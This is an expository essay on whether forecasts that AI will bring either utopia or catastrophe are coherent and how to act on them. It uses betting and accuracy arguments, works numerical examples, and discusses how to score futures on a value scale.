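# Expecting both very good and very bad outcomes from AI: whether the forecast is coherent and how to act on it

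## What a forecast of both extremes says

In the worst forecasts of the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI), AI systems kill everyone, or humanity permanently loses control of its future. In the best, people use AI to end most disease and poverty and go on to build a civilization far better than any so far. Many of the people who build and study AI think each extreme has a real chance of happening, and some of them think the outcome is more likely to be one of these extremes than something in between.

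In other fields, it is ordinary to forecast two very different outcomes. When a hurricane is moving up a coast and may still turn out to sea, a meteorologist can give even odds that it will hit a particular town, and people don't take this to mean that the town will get a storm of half the strength. Expecting both very good and very bad outcomes from AI can sound like a contradiction, or like a way of never being wrong. It is less obvious that this kind of forecast makes sense for the future of humanity, or what a person who holds one should do.

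### People who expect both

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written at length about both extremes. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he tried to describe a world with powerful AI in which everything goes right. By powerful AI he meant, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought most people were "underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be" and also "underestimating how bad the risks could be".

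Amodei's January 2026 essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists five groups of them: AI systems with hostile aims of their own, terrorists who use AI to cause destruction, states or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, and the side effects of very fast change. He still thought "our odds are good". Near the end, he wrote that humanity will either pass the test and build the society described in the earlier essay, or "succumb to slavery and destruction".

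Amodei has held this view since. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that companies must slow down because a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents could do catastrophic damage. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called AI capable of "great good and great ill".

The heads of the other leading laboratories say much the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that AI leaves humanity "little margin for error" over the next decade. According to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), he expects the same models to be able to cure diseases or unlock fusion energy, and to help someone design a pathogen. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects extraordinary benefits too. TechRadar's *'We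 can't get it back'* covers an interview in which he named two ways things could go "really wrong". Humanity could cede control to AI systems and be unable to take it back, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful.

All three run companies that sell AI, so they have a commercial reason to talk up its benefits. Amodei concedes in the 2024 essay that AI companies that do this can sound like propagandists. Anthropic has also been accused of hype for talking about AI's dangers. The quotations are therefore good evidence that prominent people publicly hold the view, but they do little to show that it is right.

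They also leave out most of the numbers. People in the field do give a p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of these estimates. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, at 10% to 20%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society.

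Even when people agree on what p(doom) means, a figure of 20% covers only the bad outcomes. The other 80% might all be wonderful futures, or all be much like the present. Two people can give the same figure and disagree about nearly everything else, so a forecaster needs to give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes.

### The vocabulary

An *outcome distribution* is an assignment of probabilities to all the ways the future could go, adding up to 100%. To compare the outcomes, a forecaster also needs a number for how good each one is. A simple scale puts human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future, the best one that humanity could actually reach, at 100. A future scores 50 if the step up from extinction to that future is worth as much as the step from there to the best. (Some futures might be worse than extinction and would need negative numbers; the simple scale leaves them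 out.)

The *expected value* is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values, which is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. *Variance* measures how far outcomes lie from this average. It is the average of their squared distances from it, also weighted by probability. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, so it is measured in points on the original scale.

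A *peak* is a value around which probability is concentrated. A forecast is *two-peaked* (or bimodal) when much of its probability lies near two separate values and little lies between them. A forecast is *wide* when it gives real probability to very different outcomes, however many peaks it has. People often use "two-peaked" and "wide" interchangeably, but the difference matters later in this report.

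### Three forecasts with the same average

Take three forecasts of the long-run future on the scale from 0 to 100.

- **Certain 50.** The future will have a value of exactly 50.
- **Even spread.** Every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely.
- **All or nothing.** There is a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 100.

All three have an expected value of 50. In certain 50, that is the only possible value. In the even spread, each value below 50 is balanced by one equally far above it, so the average is 50. For all or nothing, the expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.

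The forecasts have different standard deviations. Certain 50 has a standard deviation of zero. For an even spread, the variance is the square of the range's width divided by 12, here 100² / 12, or about 833, so the standard deviation is about 29. In all or nothing, both outcomes lie 50 points from the average, so the standard deviation is 50.

| Forecast | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of a value below 10 | Chance of 40 to 60 | Chance of a value above 90 |
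|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Even spread | 50 | about 29 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| All or nothing | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The last three columns show what each forecaster thinks will happen. The "certain 50" forecaster is sure that the future will be halfway between extinction and the best outcome. The "even spread" forecaster gives disaster and near-perfection a 10% chance each, and gives the outcomes between them 80%. The "all or nothing" forecaster is sure that the future will be at one end or the other, but has no view about which.

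For that last person, the average is a value that will not occur, just as a die averages 3.5 over many rolls but never lands on 3.5. This is easy to forget when thinking about the future of the world, because "the expected value is 50" sounds like "expect a 50". The median, the value with half the probability on each side, is no safer as a summary, because a slight change in the odds can move it from one end of the scale to the other. It is 100 if the best future has a 51% chance and extinction 49%, and 0 if those odds are reversed, while the average only falls from 51 to 49.

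All or nothing is also the widest possible forecast on this scale. Values run from 0 to 100, so the square of a value is at most 100 times the value. A forecast with average *m* therefore has a variance of at most *m* × (100 − *m*). With an average of 50, the maximum is 2,500, which is reached only when all the probability is on 0 and 100.

To tell how many peaks a forecast has, one has to look at where the probability lies, because a large standard deviation doesn't show that there are two. Suppose someone puts half their probability on 21 and half on 79. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 29, about the same as for the even spread. But this forecast has two peaks and gives no probability to extinction or to anything close to the best future, while the even spread has no peaks and includes both outcomes.

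The peaks don't have to be equal either. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction 20%, which is within the range of the figures above, and the best feasible future the remaining 80%. The average is 80 and the standard deviation is 40, so the forecast is optimistic but still very wide. Someone who gives extinction 99.99% and the best future 0.01% also allows for both extremes, but the standard deviation is only 1 point, so that person doesn't expect both in any useful sense.

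### Three claims that people run together

In conversation, people may say "it could go either way" or "probably somewhere in the middle" whether they expect a middling future, expect one extreme or the other, or have no idea. Different events would count against each of these three views.

Commentators on AI often expect a middling future. The Week's *Future of generative AI*, for example, contrasts utopia with the end of civilization and concludes that the truth will probably lie "somewhere in between", as it often does with new technology. Read literally, this is a softer version of certain 50, in which most of the probability sits in the middle and both extremes are unlikely. The record of past technologies is a real reason to expect this, although someone who thinks AI differs in kind from earlier inventions will not give it much weight. But the phrase is ambiguous, because the *average*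 of the all-or-nothing forecast also lies somewhere in between. Two people can agree on the phrase while one thinks a middling future nearly certain and the other thinks it nearly impossible.

Even people who know the subject well say they have no idea. Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* ("abundance or catastrophe?", 2026) reports a July 2026 post in which Hassabis wrote that nobody in the world knows for sure what will happen and that the experts disagree among themselves. Hinton, having given a figure of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton's doubt is about the number, which is different from doubt about the outcome. A person who has tossed a coin thousands of times can be quite sure that the chance of heads is 50% and still not know how the next toss will land.

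The even spread makes specific claims, such as that the chance of a value below 25 is exactly 25%, so it doesn't represent having no idea. It also depends on which quantity the probability is spread over. A forecaster who knows nothing about how much of humanity's potential the future will realize might treat every share from none to all as equally likely. If this forecaster also thinks that value rises with the square of that share, then realizing half the potential scores only 25, and the chance of a value below 25 is 50%, twice what an even spread over value gives. Someone who really has no idea may do better to decline to give a single distribution, but then needs a way to make decisions without one.

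The claim that the future will go to one extreme or the other is much bolder than "I have no idea". It implies that the middle is improbable, and anyone who makes it needs to give a reason. Asking for the probability of a future between 40 and 60 is a quick way to tell the three views apart. Someone who expects a middling future gives a high probability. Someone who has no idea gives no answer, or a range too broad to be informative. Someone who expects an extreme gives a probability close to zero, and would be badly wrong if the future turned out at 50.

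Amodei's forecast is hard to classify by this test. His sentence about surviving the test or succumbing to destruction describes only the two extremes. But the same essay describes futures that fit neither, such as one in which AI systems constantly watch people and tell them what to do, so that they lead pleasant lives without freedom or pride in what they accomplish. His forecast covers a wide range of outcomes, but he gives no probabilities for these futures, so we can't tell from the essays whether it has two peaks.

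In the November essay, Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He had told CNN in September, in remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, that a flat 10% sounds like a roll of the dice. He said it is more illuminating to say that the future "forks into different paths", some with a very low risk and some with a higher one.

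Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if companies and governments choose well and 34% if they choose badly, and that there is a 75% chance that they choose well. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34% = 10%. So a single estimate of 10% is compatible with the view that the risk depends heavily on what they choose. The 10% is enough for an onlooker who only wants to know how worried to be, but anyone with influence over the choice needs the two separate figures and needs to know which choices lead to which risk. Working that out may be hard. Amodei thinks that going too fast is dangerous, but also that going too slowly could leave the wrong people in charge of the technology and make the risk very high again.

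### The questions a forecaster meets

Before acting on a forecast of both extremes, a person should check that it is *coherent*, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability, so that no set of bets they accept as fair would guarantee them a loss. They then have to say what the numbers on their scale mean, including what makes one future twice as good as another and where to put futures worse than extinction. Only then can they ask whether their probability gathers around two values, because a forecast with two peaks on one scale may have a single peak on another.

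Other people's forecasts, such as those in surveys of AI researchers, become useful at this point. The forecaster has to work out what the answers mean and how to combine them, because the average forecast of a group split between confident optimists and confident pessimists can look like that of a group whose members are each unsure.

The forecaster then has to decide how to act. If an even gamble between 0 and 100 is worth as much as a certain 50, only the average matters. If it is worth less, the spread matters too, and the forecaster needs a rule for how much. The rule has to account for a dislike of risk and for probabilities as shaky as Hinton takes his own to be. The forecaster also has to use it to choose between trying to make the good extreme more likely and trying to improve whichever future arrives. As new evidence comes in, the forecast will need revising. If it has two peaks,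 that may mean moving probability from one peak to the other without adding any to the middle.

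## Testing whether the forecast is coherent

Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that the long-run future will be extremely good and a 50% chance that it will be extremely bad. Omar gives 45% to extremely good, 30% to extremely bad and 25% to neither. Both expect very good and very bad outcomes, but Ruth's forecast is incoherent because her two outcomes can't both happen and their probabilities add up to 110%.

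A coherent forecast obeys three rules. No probability is below zero. Anything certain to be true has a probability of 100%. And when two outcomes can't both happen, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their separate probabilities. Ruth's figures break these rules because they would make "extremely good or extremely bad" 110% likely, and no probability can exceed 100%.

Philosophers usually give two kinds of reason for obeying these rules, as *Should we agree?* (2022) explains. Pragmatic arguments, such as the betting argument, are about what happens when people act on their beliefs. Epistemic arguments are about the beliefs themselves, for instance how close they come to the truth.

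### The betting argument

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the future is extremely good and nothing otherwise. Ruth thinks this outcome is 60% likely, so she should consider 60 cents a fair price for buying or selling the ticket. By the same reasoning, her fair price for a similar ticket on an extremely bad future is 50 cents.

A bookmaker sells her both tickets for $1.10. If the future is extremely good or extremely bad, one ticket pays $1 and she loses 10 cents. If it is neither, she loses $1.10. The bookmaker profits in all three cases and doesn't need to know anything about AI.

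Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) describes someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket on rain and 60 cents for a ticket on no rain. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the loss is always 10 cents. Ruth can lose more because it's possible that neither of her two outcomes happens, in which case neither bet pays.

She would also lose money if her probabilities added up to less than 100%. If she gave 45% to good, 30% to bad and 15% to neither, the bookmaker would buy all three tickets from her for 90 cents, and she would have to pay out $1 whichever outcome occurred.

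No set of bets at Omar's prices can guarantee him a loss. Suppose he buys *a* tickets on good, *b* on bad and *c* on neither, with negative numbers for tickets he sells. He pays 0.45*a* + 0.30*b* + 0.25*c* and gets back *a*, *b* or *c* dollars, depending on what happens. His average payout, weighted by his own probabilities, is also 0.45*a* + 0.30*b* + 0.25*c*, so his average gain is zero. If he lost money in all three cases, that average would be negative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the general result in 1955.

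The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and philosophers still disagree about what it proves. Ruth can refuse to bet. She might also meet a foolish bookmaker who buys both tickets from her for $1.10, which would guarantee her a profit. And two bets that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together: a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both. Also, nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out when everyone is dead.

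So the bets are better seen as a way to expose a fault in how Ruth values things. Her pair of tickets can never pay more than $1 and may pay nothing, yet by her own figures it is worth $1.10. That is a mistake even if she never meets a bookmaker. The argument assumes that her probabilities guide what she would pay for things, but anyone who wants to use a forecast to make decisions has already accepted something like this.

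### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument uses a penalty that doesn't involve money, known as the Brier score. Each claim gets a value of 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecaster's probabilities and these values, and a lower score is better.

If the future is extremely good, Ruth's gaps are 0.4 and 0.5, so her penalty is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. Compare her with someone who gives 55% to extremely good and 45% to extremely bad:

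| What happens | Penalty for 60% and 50% | Penalty for 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Extremely bad | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Neither | 0.610 | 0.505 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in every row. Ruth can work this out without knowing what will happen, so she has no reason to stick with her numbers.

The philosopher James Joyce gave the original version of this argument in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the modern theorem, which covers the Brier score and many other penalties. Under these penalties, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that does better whatever happens, and no coherent forecast has any such alternative.

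The argument is weakest in its choice of penalty. Ben Levinstein argues that how much it matters to be right about something can depend on how the world turns out, and the argument fails if the penalty reflects this. This could well apply to AI, since someone might think an accurate warning matters far more if a catastrophe is coming.

Neither argument is a reason to think Omar's 45%, 30% and 25% are accurate. Probabilities taken from a horoscope would pass both tests if they added up to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% for doom would pass too, as would an equally confident forecast of paradise. Certain 50, the even spread and all or nothing are also coherent. Checking for coherence can reveal that a forecast is broken, but we need evidence about AI to tell whether a coherent forecast is any good.

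### Why both extremes can be likely

Utopia and extinction may both depend on whether AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. A coherent forecast of both extremes can still look strange, because they seem like opposites and it is natural to assume that a reason to expect one is a reason not to expect the other.

Omar might reach his numbers in two stages. He first asks whether AI will become powerful, in roughly Amodei's sense, and says 80%. Then he asks how things will go in each case. If AI does become powerful, he thinks a middling future is unlikely. If it doesn't, he expects the world to carry on much as before, with a small chance of great success and a 10% chance of disaster from something else, such as nuclear war. (The figures are invented.)

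| | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI becomes powerful (80%) | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| If it does not (20%) | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Overall | 45% | 30% | 25% |

For the bottom row, he multiplies each figure by the chance of its branch and adds the results. The chance of an extremely good outcome is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%. The chance of an extremely bad one is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%, and the chance of neither is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 85% = 25%.

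Now suppose Omar becomes convinced that progress in AI may stall, and cuts the 80% to 40%. His probability of an extremely good outcome falls to 25% and of an extremely bad one to 20%, while his probability of an outcome that is neither rises to 55%. He now thinks both extremes are less likely, although he hasn't changed his mind about whether powerful AI would be good or bad.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes that the possibilities of large gains and of existential risk "are correlated". The world in which AI could do most for living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival. This doesn't mean that the two *outcomes* tend to occur together. In Omar's forecast they exclude each other, so the arrival of one would rule out the other. It is the chances of the two that rise and fall together. (Jones goes on to model how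 much risk the gains would justify, which comes up later.)

The tree also helps show what people disagree about. *AI as a psychosocial singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers" as denominations of the same religion. Both expect rapid and unprecedented change. In Omar's terms, they agree about the first stage but disagree about the second.

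Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), reject the first stage. They see AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, and contrast this view with both utopian and dystopian visions.

In *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all, or cures all diseases?*, Vinay Prasad isn't sure that an AI able to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, could also design a virus that kills everyone or cure all cancer, as some people reason. Prasad's doubt is that biology doesn't advance the way mathematics does. If that is right, both extremes are less likely. Prasad also argues that natural selection would favor milder and more transmissible strains of an engineered virus, as happened with the Omicron variant of COVID. If so, that kind of catastrophe is less likely, but the chance of curing cancer is unchanged.

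### Being an optimist and a pessimist at once

People who talk about both extremes often find that others hear only one. In the 2024 essay, Amodei complained that people take him for a pessimist or "doomer" because he talks about risks. In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker similarly asked him to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry". In The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei answers that his messaging has covered risks and benefits about equally.

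The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" conflict only if each has to describe a person's whole forecast. Lena gives 5% to an extremely good future, 1% to an extremely bad one and 94% to neither. Omar gives 45% to an extremely good future, 30% to an extremely bad one and 25% to neither. He can be both more optimistic and more pessimistic than Lena because he gives much less probability to the outcomes in between.

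Critics of the AI companies sometimes object to the companies' motives or actions rather than to the forecast. These are separate objections, because a person can have coherent probabilities and still act badly on them. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and calls the essay "a pitch deck too". This may be a fair criticism of Amodei's motives, or of building the technology at all.

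It would be incoherent for an executive to tell investors that AI will probably turn out extremely well and tell legislators that it will probably end in disaster. "Probably" means more than 50%, so the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. The claims can be consistent if the executive tells legislators that AI will probably end in disaster *unless they act*, because the executive may expect them to act.

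### Whether the extremes deserve so much weight

*(M)ending the World*, an essay on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), compares building it to pressing a button that might solve all the world's problems or kill everyone. The essay argues that if the chance of each outcome is tiny, neither happens in the overwhelming majority of futures. It quotes the blogger Freddie deBoer, who says that the world mostly going on as it has is "always the best bet you can make".

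The arithmetic in the button argument is correct, but the argument assumes the probabilities that are in dispute. If the two extremes have a 1% chance each, 98% is left for the middle, but if they have chances of 45% and 30%, only 25% is left. Being able to imagine many middling futures doesn't make any of them likely, either. *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a claim that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. People could write hundreds of stories in which this happens and hundreds in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the two outcomes equally likely. The same is true of stories about AI, however they end.

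DeBoer's bet has better support, because it has usually been right. Prasad recalls promises that doctors would use genomics to choose people's blood pressure pills by 2015 and that a cure for all cancer was coming. This record gives Omar a reason to lower his 80% for the first stage. It is weaker evidence against extinction than against utopia, because if a bet on survival had failed, no one would be alive to record it.

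It is also odd to call Omar overconfident, since he doesn't give any of the three outcomes even a 50% chance. Lena, who gives the middle outcome 94%, is much surer of what will happen. The word does fit people who rule out the middle. In a comment on *The other side of the tidal wave*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one writer claims that without a utopia built by aligned AI "we pretty much die-for-sure", and that there is nothing much in between for the world to settle into. Someone who really gave the middle 0% should be willing to stake a fortune against it to win a cent. Justifying that certainty would take a very strong argument, and vividly imagining the two extremes doesn't provide one.

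### Whether the forecast says anything

Stephen Hawking once said that powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing" in human history, and that we don't know which. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking* described him as sitting on the fence. Hot Air's *Stephen Hawking* (2017) mocked similar remarks with the line "It could go either way, really."

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, concludes roughly that both sides have problems and we all have to do our best. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) called this conclusion generic and unproductive. ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026) said the film's approach sounds "frustratingly noncommittal" but also reflects how uncertain everyone is.

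Some statements about AI really are empty. A forum comment, *Falsifiability is not symmetric*, gives the example of a theory on which the sky could be green or not green. Nothing could ever count against it, and nothing could count against "AI will turn out well, or badly, or somewhere in between" either. Hawking's line about the best or the worst thing is different because it leaves out the middle. It would be false if AI turned out to matter about as much as the washing machine. (He was less bold in the remarks that Hot Air mocked, where he also allowed that AI might simply ignore us.)

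With probabilities attached, the forecast says a good deal more, and we can score it. These are the Brier penalties for Omar and Lena, counting all three outcomes:

| What happens | Omar (45%, 30%, 25%) | Lena (5%, 1%, 94%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0.455 | 1.786 |
| Extremely bad | 0.755 | 1.866 |
| Neither | 0.855 | 0.006 |

Omar does much better than Lena if either extreme arrives and much worse if neither does, so he has certainly committed himself to something.

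In practice, the score may still come too late to be useful, or never come. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related criticism of people who expect AI to kill everyone. The more specific criticism in the forum comment is that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect doom, rarely offer new predictions about what will happen *before* it. Omar is open to the same criticism. For anyone to check his forecast in time, he has to say what he expects to see along the way.

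### Hoping and fearing

Someone with Omar's forecast will probably both hope for powerful AI and fear it, which some philosophers would find suspicious. According to LSE's *Mental Conflict*, Donald Davidson held that if we understand a person as rational and as having a certain attitude, we have to accept that they don't also have the opposing one.

A person can't rationally believe both that AI will kill everyone and that it won't. Emotions seem to work differently. Patricia Greenspan argued in a 1980 paper, which Hili Razinsky discusses, that ambivalent emotions can be rational because emotions are not judgments. On her view, having an emotion means taking it to be appropriate, and two opposed emotions can both be appropriate. A patient waiting for an operation that may cure or kill has good reason to feel both hope and fear. Giving up either would mean ignoring one of the possible outcomes.

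Omar is in the same position. He feels both hope and fear about AI becoming powerful, hope because of the 55% chance of a good outcome and fear because of the 35% chance of a bad one.

*Mixed Feelings Modeled with the Fuzzy Logical Hexagon* (Restović, 2025) proposes a logic in which a person can feel desire, fear and indifference toward the same state of affairs, in shares that add up to 100%. These shares measure a mixture of feelings, not the probability of each outcome, although they look like a probability forecast. For example, a nervous flyer may feel almost nothing but fear on a plane while knowing that a crash is very unlikely.

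Feelings cause trouble when they determine the probabilities. *AI as a psychosocial singularity* finds that people tend to cling to one extreme or "oscillate violently between the two". If Omar gives 70% to an extremely good future in a cheerful week and 70% to an extremely bad one in a gloomy week, having learned nothing in between, he has made a mistake, even though each forecast is coherent on its own. Coherence over time requires further rules for revising forecasts.

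### When the figures add up to more than 100%

Ruth's mistake is easy to make because people seldom state all their probabilities at once. She might give a journalist her 60% in the spring and answer a questionnaire with 50% in the autumn. Each figure sounds reasonable, and nobody compares them.

The rule about adding applies only to outcomes that can't both happen, so a total above 100% isn't always a mistake. If Ruth's 60% was for AI curing most diseases and her 50% was for AI causing human extinction, both could happen, one after the other. Her figures are then coherent as long as she gives at least a 10% chance to AI doing both.

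Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes should also be added only when they depend on the same conditions. When Omar cut his chance of powerful AI to 40%, he still thought an extremely good future was 55% likely *if* AI became powerful, and he put the overall chance of a future that was neither extremely good nor extremely bad at 55%. Those two figures also add up to 110%, but the first applies only if AI becomes powerful, and his overall chance of an extremely good future was 25%.

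If Ruth meant two outcomes that exclude each other, she has to change her numbers. It would be better to start over and divide 100% among all three outcomes at once than to shrink both numbers in proportion. Shrinking them gives about 55% and 45%, which leaves nothing for the middle. She would then be certain of an extreme only because nobody had asked her about anything else.

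## Setting a scale for good and bad futures

Omar gives a 45% chance to an extremely good future, 30% to an extremely bad one and 25% to neither. Suppose governments could sign a treaty that permanently rules out powerful AI and guarantees a middling future. Omar can't work out from his probabilities alone whether to support the treaty.

Suppose Omar's two extremes are extinction, which scores 0, and the best feasible future, which scores 100. If a middling future scores 50, his forecast has an average of 0.45 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 57.5, which beats the treaty. If a middling future scores 80, the average is 65 and the treaty is better. Omar's probabilities and his ranking of the futures are the same in both cases. The decision depends on how far apart the three futures are, which the words "extremely good" don't specify.

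### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, base their scale on the gambles people would accept on a civilization's behalf, since nobody can measure a civilization's value directly. Under the definition in their forum summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), future X is twice as good as future Y if a guarantee of Y is worth exactly as much as a coin toss that leads to X on heads and to extinction within a few centuries on tails.

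The same method gives a score to any future between extinction and the best feasible future. Omar imagines having a middling future for certain and being able to swap it for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If he would refuse the gamble at a 70% chance of the best future, accept it at 90% and not care either way at 80%, the middling future scores 80.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. There is a 0.01% chance of a future at least that good, and some of those futures could score above 100.

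The method works only if a person can compare any two gambles and doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their preferences must also satisfy Independence, which means that if they prefer one gamble to another, they still prefer it when both include the same added chance of a third outcome. Some moral views hold that certain futures can't be compared, and those views don't yield this kind of scale.

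On a scale made from gambles, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth the same as a certain 50 by definition, because the scores already include any caution about risk. A forecaster could instead score futures by adding up everyone's well-being, and then decide separately how much risk to accept for a higher total. Economists use curved utility functions for that second step. Anyone who mixes the two scales may count caution twice. For example, they might give the middling future 80 because they dislike the gamble, then mark the gamble down again for being risky.

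### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill try the method on a future they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

Most people would call this extremely good. Moorhouse and MacAskill's intuition is strongly against swapping it for a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction, which would put common-sense utopia well above 10 on the scale. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Assadi, also reports the intuition that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% risk of extinction, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

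Even so, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition is probably wrong, partly because the reachable universe is so large. On a *linear* view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, so two equally happy solar systems are twice as good as one. Common-sense utopia fills one solar system, but about 10²² star systems are within reach. On this view, even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

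The other reason is that flaws may multiply. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, how people treat digital minds and how they divide up space. A future that scores 80% on every factor then has 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the maximum value. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average future has about 3%.

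To illustrate the disagreement, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 80 points out of 100 on a view with a low ceiling on value, and 0.01 on a linear view. Taken literally, the linear view implies a far lower score, about 100 divided by 10²². In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of futures with such low scores as barren or neutral, since our own world with all the harm removed might also be only a tiny fraction as good as the best future.

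It is hard to say which score is right. Few moral intuitions are firmer than the refusal to gamble away a hundred billion happy people at odds of nine to one against, while nobody can really picture 10²² inhabited star systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people are badly placed to judge, because a future just within reach tends to look like nearly everything they could want until they get there. That is a reason to distrust the score of 80, but it does little to support the score of 0.01.

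### One forecast on two scales

The choice of scale can change the shape of a forecast. Nadia thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction. In the other 70% of cases, civilization survives, puts some share of the reachable universe to the best possible use, and leaves the rest empty. She thinks every share from none to all is equally likely.

| Score | Chance with a low ceiling | Chance on a linear scale |
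|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 30% | 37% |
| 10 to 80 | almost 0% | 49% |
| 80 to 100 | almost 70% | 14% |

With a low ceiling, a single happy solar system scores 80, so almost every future in which civilization survives falls between 80 and 100. Nadia's forecast then has two peaks with nothing between them. On the linear scale, it has one peak, at extinction, and the rest is spread evenly. She expects the same events in both columns, so she has to choose a scale before she can accept or reject Dichotomy, Forethought's name for the claim that the future's value is very strongly two-peaked whatever we do.

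If she is unsure which moral view is correct and gives each a 50% chance, common-sense utopia's score depends on how she compares value across the two views. Averaging 80 and 0.01 gives about 40, but this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on both views. She could instead assume that common-sense utopia is equally good on both, and call its value one unit. The best feasible future is then worth 1.25 units on the low-ceiling view and 10,000 on the linear view. The average is about 5,000, so common-sense utopia scores only 0.02.

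In a comment under the forum summary, MacAskill wrote that fixing 0 and 100 across moral views "would be a big mistake". The essay gives an example from around the 1920s, when cosmologists began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who had fixed 0 and 100 would have had to cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. Philosophers have no agreed method for comparing value across moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean toward giving linear views more weight than a simple average does, but they don't insist on this.

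### Futures worse than extinction

Moorhouse and MacAskill chose to score extinction as 0, but the zero could go elsewhere, as on a temperature scale. Adding 20 to every score would change no decision, but it would change the ratios. A future that scores 80 now has twice the score of one that scores 40, but after the shift they would score 100 and 60. On their scale, "twice as good" therefore means twice as far above extinction.

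Some futures are worse than extinction. The forum essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model with multiplied factors leaves these out, since the product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never negative. One way to score such a future is to compare certain extinction with a gamble between that future and the best feasible one. If the two options are equally good when the chance of the best future is *q*, the bad future scores −100 × *q* / (1 − *q*). Someone who is indifferent at even odds gives it −100, and someone who needs a 99% chance of the best future gives it −9,900.

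In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the worst feasible future has a value of −100 on some moral views and −1,000,000 on another. A value of −1,000,000 corresponds to insisting on a chance of about 99.99%.

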